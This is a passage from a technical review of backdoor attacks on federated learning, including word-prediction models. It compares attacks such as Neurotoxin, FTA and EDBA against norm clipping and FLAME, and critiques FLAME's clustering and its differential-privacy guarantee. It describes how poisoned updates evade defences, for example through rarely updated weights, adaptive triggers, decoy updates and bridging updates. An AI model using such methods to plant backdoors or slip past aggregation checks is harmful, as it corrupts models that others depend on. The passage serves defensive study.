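A backdoor also lasts longer if honest clients rarely update the weights that hold it. Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang, Panda and colleagues published in 2022, places the backdoor in such weights. Suppose a model has four weights and honest updates mostly change the first two. Later rounds will soon overwrite a backdoor in those two, but a backdoor in the last two can survive long after the attacker has left. Choosing rarely updated weights therefore lowers $f$ even when the attacker's chosen inputs are fairly common.

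In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared how long several backdoors lasted on a server without defences. The attackers took part in at most 100 rounds and then stopped. On Fashion-MNIST, after 500 rounds, the ordinary attack's backdoor accuracy had fallen to about 12%, while Neurotoxin's was still about 82%.

A durable attack may still fail to implant its backdoor under clipping. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with and without a clipping bound of 3 in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). The table gives backdoor accuracy for six of them.

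| Attack | No defence | Clipping with a bound of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 100.00% | 10.31% |
| Neurotoxin | 95.15% | 10.09% |
| Chameleon | 97.47% | 95.31% |
| IBA | 99.42% | 99.50% |
| A3FL | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| EDBA | 100.00% | 99.75% |

Clipping stopped Neurotoxin almost as completely as it stopped boosting. This may be because weights that honest training barely updates often have little effect on the model's output, so a backdoor stored in them may need a larger change. If so, the attack lowers $f$ but also increases the distance the model has to move.

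Clipping barely affected the other four attacks. IBA, A3FL and EDBA (the paper's own method) adapt the trigger, the mark that activates the backdoor, to the model instead of using a fixed pattern. The model probably needs less retraining to respond to such a trigger, so updates with a smaller norm are enough. Chameleon's durability comes from the choice of the backdoor's labels.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their own attack against its rivals, and their defence tests assume that attackers control 25% of clients. The seventh attack, plain data poisoning with a fixed pattern, reached only 9.43% without any defence. That is surprisingly low, because a single unboosted attacker in the non-cooperative study averaged 86% on the same dataset. The settings for that baseline may have been poor, and the same may be true of other rivals. Poor settings would make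 an attack weaker, so it is harder to use them to explain why clipping failed almost completely against four attacks.

Qiao and colleagues also found that clipping could undermine Neurotoxin on three datasets. On a fourth, it failed against every attack they tried.

### Honest updates that are themselves long

The fourth dataset was FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. Qiao and colleagues recalculated the clipping bound in each round by averaging the norms of the updates, leaving out the largest and smallest. Clipping greatly weakened the older attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On FEMNIST, according to Qiao and colleagues, the bound was too loose to shrink the poisoned updates effectively because the honest updates were large, with norms of 1.2 at round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

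With ten clients in a round and a server learning rate of 1, a bound of 1.2 lets one attacker move the model by up to 0.12, while a bound of 0.3 allows only 0.03. Better tuning would not easily fix this, because the bound already followed the lengths of the updates, and a lower bound would have shortened even more honest updates. Clipping works best when a backdoor needs a much longer update than honest clients send, and the backdoor on FEMNIST may not have needed one.

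The older attacks may also have failed on the three datasets other than FEMNIST partly because they started too early. Attacks on those datasets began at the start of training, whereas the FEMNIST attack began when the model was close to converging. Qiao and colleagues point out that honest updates are large early in training and tend to share a direction, so they can overpower poisoned ones.

It is also unclear whether the round 10 measurement was taken 10 rounds into training or 10 rounds into the attack. In a separate accuracy test, the FEMNIST attack started at round 200. If the measurement was taken 10 rounds into training, it is weak evidence about honest updates during the attack, because norms change as a model converges. Starting the attacks at the same stage on both datasets would show how much of the difference comes from update norms.

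FTA is better evidence against the premise. It uses a small extra network to produce a different faint trigger for each image. The trigger makes the classifier's internal features for the altered image resemble those of the target class before the classifier is retrained, so little retraining is needed. Clipping affected FTA less than the other attacks, and its success rate ended above 98% on FEMNIST. On the other three datasets, FTA succeeded under a bound tight enough to hold back older attacks.

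The comparison with older attacks on the same dataset avoids the problem of timing, because all the attacks started at the same stage. It therefore gives good reason to think that the design of a trigger can reduce the length of update an attacker needs. The disadvantage for the attacker is that someone has to alter each image to use the backdoor, whereas a photograph of a Southwest aeroplane needs no alteration.

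### How many clients an attacker can control

Defenders of clipping reply that many of these tests give attackers far more influence than they would have in practice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about production systems, where attackers may control so few clients that simple defences are enough. Although Qiao and colleagues designed an attack themselves, they cite that paper for the assumption that an attacker can compromise fewer than 1% of clients in practice, and for evidence that clipping works against earlier attacks.

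In a phone system with ten million clients, 1% is 100,000 phones. Controlling that many is hard if the attacker has to take over real devices, but less so if it can easily register fake ones. Attackers filled a much larger share of places in the tests, with three of ten in the attack rounds of *BAGEL* and eight of ten in the non-cooperative study. Those tests show what repeated short updates can do, but they are little evidence of what would happen on a phone keyboard.

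Sun and colleagues compared compromised shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, which would be about 113 and 11 of their 3,383 writers. With 30 clients in a round, this meant one attacker every round or one every ten rounds. The backdoor did much worse at the lower share, both without a defence and when the attacker kept within a loose bound of 10, more than three times the bound that had stopped the attack at the higher share.

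The formula gives a rough idea of when this protection should hold. The table shows the size at which the backdoor change would level off with a bound of 3, and the last column gives the average over rounds. The attacker still needs a change of 2.

| Share of the change that honest training removes per round | Attacker in every round (3.3%) | Attacker in every tenth round (0.33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
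| 5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 2 |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

An attacker who could plant a backdoor in 20 rounds by attacking every round needs about 200 when attacking every tenth round, assuming honest training undoes none of the change to the model. If honest training removes 1% of that change per round, the attacker who attacks every tenth round stays well short of the change needed. A low share of attackers therefore protects the model only if honest clients' updates undo the attackers' changes, or if training stops early enough.

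The digit experiment in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) had one attacker in every tenth round of 30 clients, the same as the lower rate in the 2019 test by Sun and colleagues, but its attackers reportedly still got past clipping. The experiments differed in several ways, including the network and how the researchers divided the digits among clients. Most relevantly, honest clients in the 2019 test could hold examples that corrected the backdoor, while those in the 2020 test had no sevens from the Swedish records.

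A low percentage of malicious clients can also be misleading, because an attacker's influence depends on its share of the updates in each round. In the FTA tests only 0.1% of clients were malicious, for example three of 3,000 on FEMNIST, but Qiao and colleagues guaranteed one of them a place in every attacked round, where it supplied a tenth of the updates. If the server had picked ten clients at random, one of those three would have appeared in only about one round in 100. So their result doesn't answer the argument about realistic numbers of attackers. *Attack of the Tails* comes closer to answering it, because it also tested random selection with between 0.5% and 5% of clients malicious, and found that fewer attackers took longer but still planted the backdoor.

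In one test in the 2025 study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a single compromised client out of 200 took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds, so it sent 20 of the 2,000 updates, or 1%. Their attack still reached 95.71% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on Tiny-ImageNet with non-IID data. This is strong evidence that a small share of updates can be enough when the attacker adapts the trigger, but the server had no defence in this test. When they tested clipping, they assumed that a quarter of all clients were compromised.

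Neither of their tests combines clipping with a low share of attackers. Clipping at 3 hardly reduced the success of their attack, perhaps because most of its updates were already shorter than the bound. If so, clipping would not do much more against the same updates when they arrive less often. This would need a direct test, ideally with hundreds of clients per round, because each attacker has less influence on the global model when more clients take part.

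Supporters and critics of clipping have different systems in mind. Supporters assume a very large pool of clients, random selection, few compromised devices and honest users whose data sometimes correct the backdoor. A phone keyboard fits most of these assumptions, but it may train for thousands of rounds, which gives a backdoor on rare inputs time to build up. Critics assume an attacker who returns regularly and chooses its inputs or trigger carefully. That is more realistic for a small group of organisations. If ten hospitals all take part in every round and an attacker controls one of them, the attacker supplies 10% of the updates throughout training.

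## How FLAME filters, clips and adds noise

FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2022, is designed to handle the poisoned updates that clipping lets through. It filters updates by direction before clipping them and adds random noise afterwards. It also replaces the fixed clipping bound $M$ with a bound $S_t$ that the server recomputes in each round $t$.

Nguyen and colleagues aim the filter at updates that differ widely in angle from the majority, which they expect to do the most harm. They leave the remaining poisoned updates to clipping and noise, because a filter strict enough to catch those that resemble honest updates would reject many honest ones too.

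### The steps of a round

Once each client $i$ has returned its trained model $W_i$, which gives the update $u_i = W_i - G$, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance $c_{ij}$ between every pair of clients.
2. It runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on these distances, admits the one group that contains a majority of the clients and rejects everyone else. Let $L$ be the number of clients it admits.
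3. It measures the norm $e_i = \|u_i\|$ of every update, including the rejected ones, and takes the median of all $n$ norms as the clipping bound $S_t$.
4. It multiplies each admitted update by the smaller of 1 and $S_t/e_i$.
5. It averages the admitted updates with equal weights and adds the average to $G$.
6. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every weight, where $\lambda$ is a small constant.

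Put together, the new global model is

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\ \text{admitted}} \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right) u_i + N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The server uses no information from earlier rounds, so a client it rejects in one round can take part in the next on the same terms as everyone else.

### Why two fixed groups can mislead the server

Some earlier defences also clustered the clients. Auror, for example, used K-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups and tries to keep each point close to its group's average. Auror used two groups, and the server discarded the smaller one as malicious.

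K-means still returns two groups when nobody is attacking, so the server throws away the smaller one and the model loses the contributions of the honest clients in it.

Dividing the updates into two groups can also fail when attackers send decoys. Suppose nine clients take part and all their updates lie in one plane, so a single angle describes each direction. Five honest updates lie between −5° and 5°, two backdoored updates lie at 30°, and two decoys lie at 150°. The tightest division into two groups separates the decoys from the other seven updates, so the server rejects the decoys and averages in both backdoored updates. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an example in which some clients inject a backdoor and others send random models.

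Using more groups doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can plant several backdoors at once. If the server sorts updates into three groups and attackers send three kinds of poisoned update, there are four kinds including the honest ones. At least two kinds must then share a group, and one of them may be the honest kind.

FLAME looks for one group that contains a majority of the clients and treats every update outside it as an outlier, whether or not the outliers resemble one another. It therefore doesn't have to guess how many kinds of update there are. In the nine-client example, the five honest updates are a majority and lie close together, while the nearest poisoned update is another 25° away. The server can keep the five and drop the other four without identifying two of them as decoys. This assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates resemble one another.

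### How HDBSCAN finds the majority group

HDBSCAN works out from the data how close two points must be to belong together, whereas its predecessor, DBSCAN, needs that distance set in advance. This is useful for FLAME because the usual angle between honest updates differs between tasks.

In an example round with seven clients, clients 1 to 5 are honest, and their updates have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Clients 6 and 7 are attackers, and their updates have norms of 4 and 6. For simplicity, the updates of clients 1 to 6 are all at a cosine distance of 0.4 from one another, so client 6's direction does not stand out. Client 7's update is at right angles to all of them, a cosine distance of 1.

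HDBSCAN first links the points into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point with the smallest total length. Here, five links of length 0.4 join clients 1 to 6, and one link of length 1 joins client 7 to the rest.

The algorithm then goes through the links from shortest to longest, merging the two groups that each link connects. The links of length 0.4 merge clients 1 to 6 into one group, and the link of length 1 adds client 7. These merges form a second tree, with single clients at the bottom and the group of all seven at the top.

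FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2 + 1$, which is 51 for 100 clients. For seven clients it is 4.5, which a server would have to round down to get 4, the smallest majority. Two groups that don't overlap can't both contain a majority, so HDBSCAN can never return two clusters. Without this setting, it could find separate clusters of honest and poisoned updates, and the server would have to decide which to trust.

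Several nested groups may be large enough, so HDBSCAN needs a way to choose. hdbscan, the software library whose implementation Nguyen and colleagues follow, measures how long a group survives as the permitted distance shrinks. It converts distance into $\lambda' = 1/\text{distance}$ (written here with a prime to distinguish it from FLAME's noise constant) and defines a cluster's stability as

$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cluster}} \left(\lambda'_p - \lambda'_{\text{birth}}\right).$$

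Here $\lambda'_{\text{birth}}$ is the value at which the cluster splits off from a larger one, and $\lambda'_p$ is the value at which the point $p$ leaves the cluster or the cluster splits.

HDBSCAN treats every sufficiently large group in the merge tree as a candidate and picks the most stable. The group of clients 1 to 6 splits off from client 7 at distance 1 and holds together down to 0.4. Each of its six members contributes $1/0.4 - 1/1 = 1.5$, so its stability is 9. The group of all seven never split off from a larger group, so its birth value is 0. It breaks up at distance 1, so each member contributes $1/1 - 0 = 1$ and its stability is 7. Smaller groups, of four or five clients, form and merge at the same distance, 0.4, so their stability is zero. HDBSCAN therefore picks clients 1 to 6, and the server rejects client 7.

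Client 6's norm of 4 makes no difference at this stage.

The hdbscan documentation describes the last step differently. If one side of a split is smaller than the minimum size, the points on that side drop out of the existing cluster instead of forming a new one. With FLAME's minimum size, the two sides of a split can't both be large enough, so there is only one cluster, and clients drop out of it as the permitted distance shrinks.

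In the seven-client example, the filter separates client 7 from the rest under both accounts, because the other six are equally far apart. Real updates are less regular, so the number of honest clients the server keeps depends on where the implementation sets the cutoff. If it kept only the clients that stay in the cluster longest, it could reject nearly half of the honest clients in a round without any attack. The filter seems strict in practice, since about 78% of the updates it rejected in Nguyen and colleagues' test on Reddit posts were honest.

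FLAME also sets HDBSCAN's minimum number of samples to 1, which removes a safeguard. HDBSCAN normally adjusts the distances before it builds the tree. For a chosen $k$, the core distance of a point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and the adjusted distance between points $a$ and $b$ is

$$\max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

This pushes isolated points further from all other points. Without it, a single stray point between two dense groups can join them into one cluster, according to hdbscan's documentation.

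With $k = 1$, the core distance is at most the distance to the nearest neighbour, which can't exceed $d(a,b)$. The adjusted distance therefore always equals the original distance, and the safeguard has no effect. Attackers could use a few intermediate updates to connect a poisoned group to the honest one. This would make the gap between the groups less useful for telling them apart, though the server might still reject the poisoned group.

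Anyone who builds the filter with this library also needs to change two default settings, which hdbscan's *API Reference* describes. By default, the library does not allow a result with only one cluster. FLAME's minimum cluster size allows at most one, so the library would label every client an outlier unless the server turns on the option that permits a single cluster. The library also treats its input as a table of coordinates by default. If the server passes it a table of cosine distances without changing that setting, the library treats each client's row as a point and computes straight-line distances between the rows. This mistake is harder to notice because the filter would still run and return a plausible group.

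These details affect published results as well as new systems. For example, an unofficial public implementation of FLAME uses the same library.

### Clipping to the median

Nguyen and colleagues found that the average norm of honest updates fell during training on three datasets, so FLAME recomputes its clipping bound each round.

In the seven-client round, the norms in order are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 4 and 6. The middle value is 1.2, so $S_t = 1.2$. The table shows what happens to each update.

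| Client | Norm | Filter | Scaling factor | Norm after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.9 | admitted | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 (honest) | 1.0 | admitted | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 (honest) | 1.1 | admitted | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 (honest) | 1.2 | admitted | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 (honest) | 1.3 | admitted | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 6 (attacker) | 4 | admitted | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 (attacker) | 6 | rejected | none | none |

Clipping shortens client 6's update by 70%, from 4 to 1.2, but client 5's by only 8%. The server then averages the six updates, so client 6 moves the global model by $1.2/6 = 0.2$. Under plain federated averaging, client 6 would have moved it by $4/7$, or about 0.57, and client 7 would have moved it by another 0.86 in its own direction.

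FLAME includes the rejected updates in the median because the filter can make mistakes. Suppose the filter had admitted both attackers and only the honest clients with norms of 1.2 and 1.3. The median of those four norms would be 2.65, more than twice the norm of any honest update, while the median of all seven would still be 1.2. Since the bound doesn't depend on which clients the filter admits, the server can compute it before, during or after clustering.

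As long as attackers are a minority, they can't push the median above the largest honest norm. If they did, all the honest norms, which are more than half of the total, would lie below the median, which is impossible. By the same argument, they can't push it below the smallest honest norm.

Attackers can still move the bound within that range. The median of the five honest norms alone is 1.1. Two very long poisoned updates raise the bound to 1.2, and two very short ones lower it to 1.0. With three attackers and four honest clients, the attackers could raise the bound to the longest honest norm.

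Norm clipping's limit on attackers also applies to FLAME, but the clipping bound is $S_t$ instead of $M$, and the divisor $L$ is the number of admitted clients instead of the number in the round. If the filter admits $k'$ attackers, their updates together can move the model by at most $k'S_t/L$. Each rejection therefore gives the remaining updates more weight. If the filter had kept only four clients in the example, including client 6, that client would have moved the model by 0.3 instead of 0.2. Rejecting honest clients loses their data and also strengthens any attacker who passes the filter.

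### The size of the noise

Nguyen and colleagues set the noise constant with a formula from differential privacy,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are privacy parameters and smaller values mean stronger privacy. They used $\lambda = 0.001$ for image classification and word prediction, and $\lambda = 0.01$ for detecting attacks in the network traffic of household devices. Their argument that such noise removes backdoors rests on a theorem that they prove only for linear models.

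At $\lambda = 0.001$, the seven-client round has $\sigma = 0.001 \times 1.2 = 0.0012$. The server draws a separate random number with this standard deviation for every weight. Because $\sigma$ is proportional to $S_t$, the noise shrinks as updates get shorter during training. Attackers who shift the median also change $\sigma$ slightly.

In a model with 2.7 million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0012 on each weight has a total length of about $0.0012 \times \sqrt{2{,}700{,}000} \approx 2$, which is longer than any clipped update in the example. But the noise is spread over millions of directions. Along the direction in which client 6 pushes the model, its standard deviation is only 0.0012, compared with a push of 0.2, so it is far too small to cancel the push directly. It can remove the backdoor only if the backdoor is sensitive to small random changes across many weights.

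In FLAME's pseudocode, the server measures each update's norm from the noisy model that clients received, but clips around the model as it was before the noise was added. This is probably a slip, because clients never received the noise-free model. The mismatch would matter in the example, where the two models are about 2 apart and the clipping bound is 1.2. The procedure works as described only if the server uses the noisy model for both calculations.

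### Whole models or updates?

A more important ambiguity is whether the filter compares whole models or updates. Nguyen and colleagues' formula takes the cosine distance between $W_i$ and $W_j$, the whole models that two clients return, and their pseudocode also passes whole models to this step. But in the text they say that the filter compares updates, and they argue that attackers gain nothing by boosting an update because this doesn't change its angle. Boosting an update can change the angle of the whole model, though, so the argument works only if the filter compares updates.

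The two versions can give very different distances. Suppose the global model has norm 10, and two clients send updates of norm 1 that are at right angles to it and to each other. In suitable coordinates, the global model is (10, 0, 0) and the clients' models are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The distance between the models is

$$1 - \frac{100}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = 1 - \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.01.$$

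The updates (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. The models point in almost the same direction because they share the large vector (10, 0, 0).

The small size of the first number isn't a problem in itself, because HDBSCAN depends on relative distances and would choose the same group if all of them were divided by 100. Comparing whole models is a problem because the result depends on the lengths of the updates as well as their directions. In the next table, the second update stays at norm 1 and the length of the first varies.

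| Norm of the first update | Distance between updates | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.296 |

Boosting the first update tenfold increases the distance between the models almost thirtyfold, while the distance between the updates stays the same.

There is a simple reason for this. When updates are short compared with the global model and at right angles to it, the distance between two models is approximately

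$$c_{ij} \approx \frac{\|u_i - u_j\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}.$$

A filter on whole models therefore groups clients by the straight-line distance between their updates, not by the angle between them.

This would change the result of the seven-client round. Suppose again that the global model has norm 10 and the updates are at right angles to it. The honest clients' models are then roughly 0.005 from one another, but client 6's boosted update puts its model at least 0.05 from all of them, so HDBSCAN would probably reject client 6 along with client 7.

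Clipping already deals with boosted updates, so FLAME needs the filter mainly to judge direction. A filter that compares models is worse at noticing a short update in an unusual direction. In the first row of the table, the short update is at right angles to the other one, yet the distance between the models is only half that for two updates of norm 1. Comparing updates therefore suits FLAME's purpose better.

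FLAME's designers probably also intended the comparison to exclude the global model. Li, Rieger and colleagues (2023) built a version of FLAME for programmable chips in *FLAIRS*, and three of them had also worked on the original. Their version subtracts the global model from each client's model, then computes cosine distances between the differences. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), by another group, restates the algorithm using distances between the clients' gradients, which also excludes the global model.

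However, an extended version of the FLAME paper still gives the formula for whole models, although one of its diagrams labels the differences from the global model. In that version, Nguyen and colleagues complain that papers claiming to defeat FLAME have misunderstood or misapplied it. They had already reported one clear case, in which a study of attacks on graph neural networks implemented the clustering without the clipping or the noise, and later corrected its claim.

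A filter that compares the wrong vectors is harder to spot than a missing component. Someone who follows the printed formula exactly will build a different filter from the one in *FLAIRS*, and the two may admit different clients from the same round. Before comparing two published results for FLAME, it is worth checking in the code whether both filters compare updates.

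## FLAME's guarantee and its authors' evidence

The case for FLAME consists of a theorem about its noise and a series of experiments. In the theorem, Nguyen and colleagues state that a differentially private model is backdoor-free if the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to its weights. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem, whose formula doesn't hold at FLAME's privacy settings. Even if it did, differential privacy at those settings would guarantee almost nothing.

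### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

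$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in E] + \delta.$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the closer the two probabilities must be, and the less anyone can learn about that record from the model.

Nguyen and colleagues use poisoned and clean data as the two datasets. If $E$ is the set of models that contain the backdoor, the inequality limits the attacker's chance of success. For example, suppose clean training produces a backdoored model by accident once in 1,000 runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, poisoned training produces one with probability at most $e^{0.5} \times 0.001 + 0.0001 \approx 0.0017$, so poisoning the data helps the attacker very little.

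The usual way to make a procedure private is to add noise. The amount of noise depends on the procedure's sensitivity $\Delta$, the greatest distance its output can move when one record changes. The classical Gaussian mechanism adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda\Delta$ to every entry of the output, where $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$, a constant that FLAME also uses.

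A server running FLAME can't calculate $\Delta$, because it never sees the clients' data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue in five steps:

1. Enough noise on a client's model would make that model private, and therefore backdoor-free.
2. The average of backdoor-free models is backdoor-free.
3. Adding separate noise to every client's model has the same effect on the average as adding noise once to the average itself.
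4. The clipping bound $S_t$ can replace the unknown sensitivities, so noise of $\lambda S_t$ is enough.
5. Filtering and clipping remove the updates with the highest sensitivity, so the noise can be small.

The claim about adding the noise once is correct, but the other four steps all have gaps. If client $i$'s noise has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the noise in the average has variance $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$, and the server can generate it in a single draw.

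### Epsilon in the thousands

Nguyen and colleagues report an $\varepsilon$ of 3,705 for image classification, 395 for network traffic and 4,191 for word prediction, and describe these as standard settings. With $\varepsilon = 3{,}705$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about $10^{1609}$. The right-hand side of the privacy inequality is then greater than 1 unless clean training produces the backdoor with a probability below one in $10^{1609}$. When the right-hand side is greater than 1, the inequality holds even for a procedure that plants the backdoor every time, because no probability exceeds 1. With $\varepsilon = 395$, the factor is still more than $10^{171}$.

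The formula for $\sigma$ also doesn't apply at these values. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state it for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and show that it can't be extended to large $\varepsilon$. They prove that, for large $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta$ of practical interest, $\sigma$ must be at least $\Delta/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The table compares this minimum with FLAME's noise, using $S_t$ as the sensitivity $\Delta$, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

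| Task | Reported $\varepsilon$ | FLAME's noise, $\sigma/S_t$ | Minimum for that $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 3,705 | 0.001 | 0.0116 |
| Network traffic | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0356 |
| Word prediction | 4,191 | 0.001 | 0.0109 |

FLAME's noise is therefore about 4 to 12 times too small even for the very weak privacy the paper reports. With noise of $0.001\,\Delta$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 500,000.

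Balle and Wang also derive an exact condition. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and write $a = \Delta/(2\sigma)$ and $b = \varepsilon\sigma/\Delta$. The noise is enough for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy exactly when

$$\Phi(a-b) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-a-b).$$

For $\sigma = 0.001\,\Delta$ and $\varepsilon = 3{,}705$, $a$ is 500 and $b$ is about 3.7. The left-hand side is then practically 1, and the last term is practically 0. So $\delta$ would have to be practically 1, and a guarantee with $\delta = 1$ excludes nothing.

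This mistake was common. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the classical formula fails when $\varepsilon$ is large enough, and lists many papers that had used it for such values.

Nguyen and colleagues don't state $\delta$, but their values of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ imply that it is about 0.0013 for images, 0.0005 for network traffic and 0.0002 for words. Each client in the network-traffic test held 2,000 to 3,000 packets, and setting $\delta$ to 1/2,000 with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of 395.6. The values of $\lambda$ are round but those of $\varepsilon$ are not, which suggests that the researchers chose the noise first and calculated $\varepsilon$ from it.

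If so, the theorem didn't determine the amount of noise. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Sun and colleagues', for finding a sufficient noise level by experiment, and present FLAME's estimate as an advantage. They say the estimate depends on the median size of the clients' datasets and the size of the model, but give no formula for it. In practice, $\lambda$ looks like another setting to tune.

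### Many records and many clients

The privacy inequality compares datasets that differ in one record, but an attacker can alter thousands of records on many clients. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the definition extends to larger differences. The guarantee weakens as the difference grows, because a procedure with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ for one record has parameter $c\varepsilon$ for $c$ records.

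A more favourable calculation for FLAME treats each client's whole dataset as one record. If the server admits all 100 clients and the bound $S_t$ stays fixed, replacing one clipped update moves the average by at most $2S_t/100 = 0.02\,S_t$. The noise is $0.001\,S_t$, a twentieth of that, so by Balle and Wang's minimum $\varepsilon$ is at least 200. With 20 attackers, the average can move by up to $0.4\,S_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 80,000.

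The classical formula requires noise of about $1.5\,S_t$ on every weight to bring $\varepsilon$ just under 1 against those 20 attackers, with $\delta = 0.0013$. That is roughly 1,500 times what FLAME adds and would almost certainly ruin the model. The true requirement may be higher, because one client's update can also affect which other clients the filter admits.

### Averages and linear models

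Nguyen and colleagues call it obvious that averaging backdoor-free models gives a backdoor-free model, although they add that a formal proof needs an aggregation rule that tolerates malicious clients. The claim can fail even for linear models, where the averaged model's scores are exactly the average of the individual models' scores. Suppose two linear models score the same photograph for the classes car, bird and truck. One gives 5, 4 and 0, and the other gives 0, 4 and 5, so they answer "car" and "truck". The averaged model gives 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so it answers "bird".

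Substituting $S_t$ for the sensitivities is also imprecise, but it makes the server add too much noise rather than too little. The derivation makes the noise variance proportional to $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the sensitivity of client $i$'s model. Nguyen and colleagues approximate this quantity by $S_t^2$. If every sensitivity were equal to $S_t$, it would be $S_t^2/n$, so with 100 clients the server adds noise with ten times the standard deviation that the derivation calls for. Two clipped updates are at most $2S_t$ apart, so the quantity is at most $4S_t^2/n$, and the approximation overestimates it whenever more than four clients take part. The extra noise is still far too little to fix the problem with $\varepsilon$.

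The argument that filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed covers only linear models. Such a model multiplies its weights $w$ by an input $x$ and adds up the results, so its output is $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a backdoor which changes $\|w\|$ or $\theta$ changes the output, and therefore has high sensitivity. But FLAME's filter measures a different angle, the one between two clients' models.

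Another flaw in the argument is that it shows large changes to the weights have high sensitivity, while FLAME needs small changes to have low sensitivity, so that a little noise can remove them. For example, a backdoor that changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) alters their length by 0.5% and their direction by less than 6°, but raises the output for the input (0, 50) from 0 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues accept that nobody has proved such results for deep networks, even when one organisation holds all the data, and they rely on experiments for those networks.

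### The result that FLAME builds on

Nguyen and colleagues cite *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) for the claim that privacy noise eliminates backdoors in ordinary training. The paper's theorem is narrower than that claim. Du, Jia and Song wanted to find poisoned examples by looking for training examples on which the model still has a high loss, meaning that it predicts their labels badly.

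They define an outlier as an example on which the best possible model's loss exceeds its average loss by at least $T$, with all losses between 0 and 1. If a private procedure trains on $n$ ordinary examples and $c$ outliers, then with probability $1-\gamma$ the expected loss on an outlier exceeds the average by at least

$$T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)^2}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}} + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right),$$

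where $\xi$ measures how far the training procedure typically ends up from the best model. Since $T$ is at most 1, the bracket must be below 0.5 for the bound to guarantee any gap. With 60,000 training examples, 95% confidence and a single outlier, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.0015, even if $\xi$ and $\delta$ are zero. With 600 outliers, or 1% of the data, it must be below about 0.0005. FLAME's $\varepsilon$ for images is millions of times larger.

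Du and colleagues also tested a backdoor on MNIST. The attacker changed four pixels in a corner of some training images and gave those images wrong labels. With 1% of the images poisoned, backdoor accuracy was 97.12% under ordinary training. Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise cut it to 0.35%, and adding the most noise in that comparison gave 0.28%. With 5% poisoned, the figures were 98.1%, 0.3% and 0.39%.

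Clipping therefore accounted for nearly all of the protection. Without noise there is no differential privacy, so the experiment is poor evidence that differential privacy stops backdoors. The experiment also used per-example clipping, which a malicious client in federated learning can skip.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a similar result in word prediction with 1,000 clients per round. Their attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, and backdoor accuracy was still 25% at a noise level of 0.1. The combinations of tight clipping and heavy noise that stopped the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

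Some researchers have obtained real guarantees from differential privacy by explicitly assuming limits on the attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls it a strong defence because it works whatever the attacker's goal, but also a weak one because it needs noise and a restricted attacker. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) proves guarantees for a bounded number of malicious users, and finds that stronger privacy doesn't always make more predictions certifiable.

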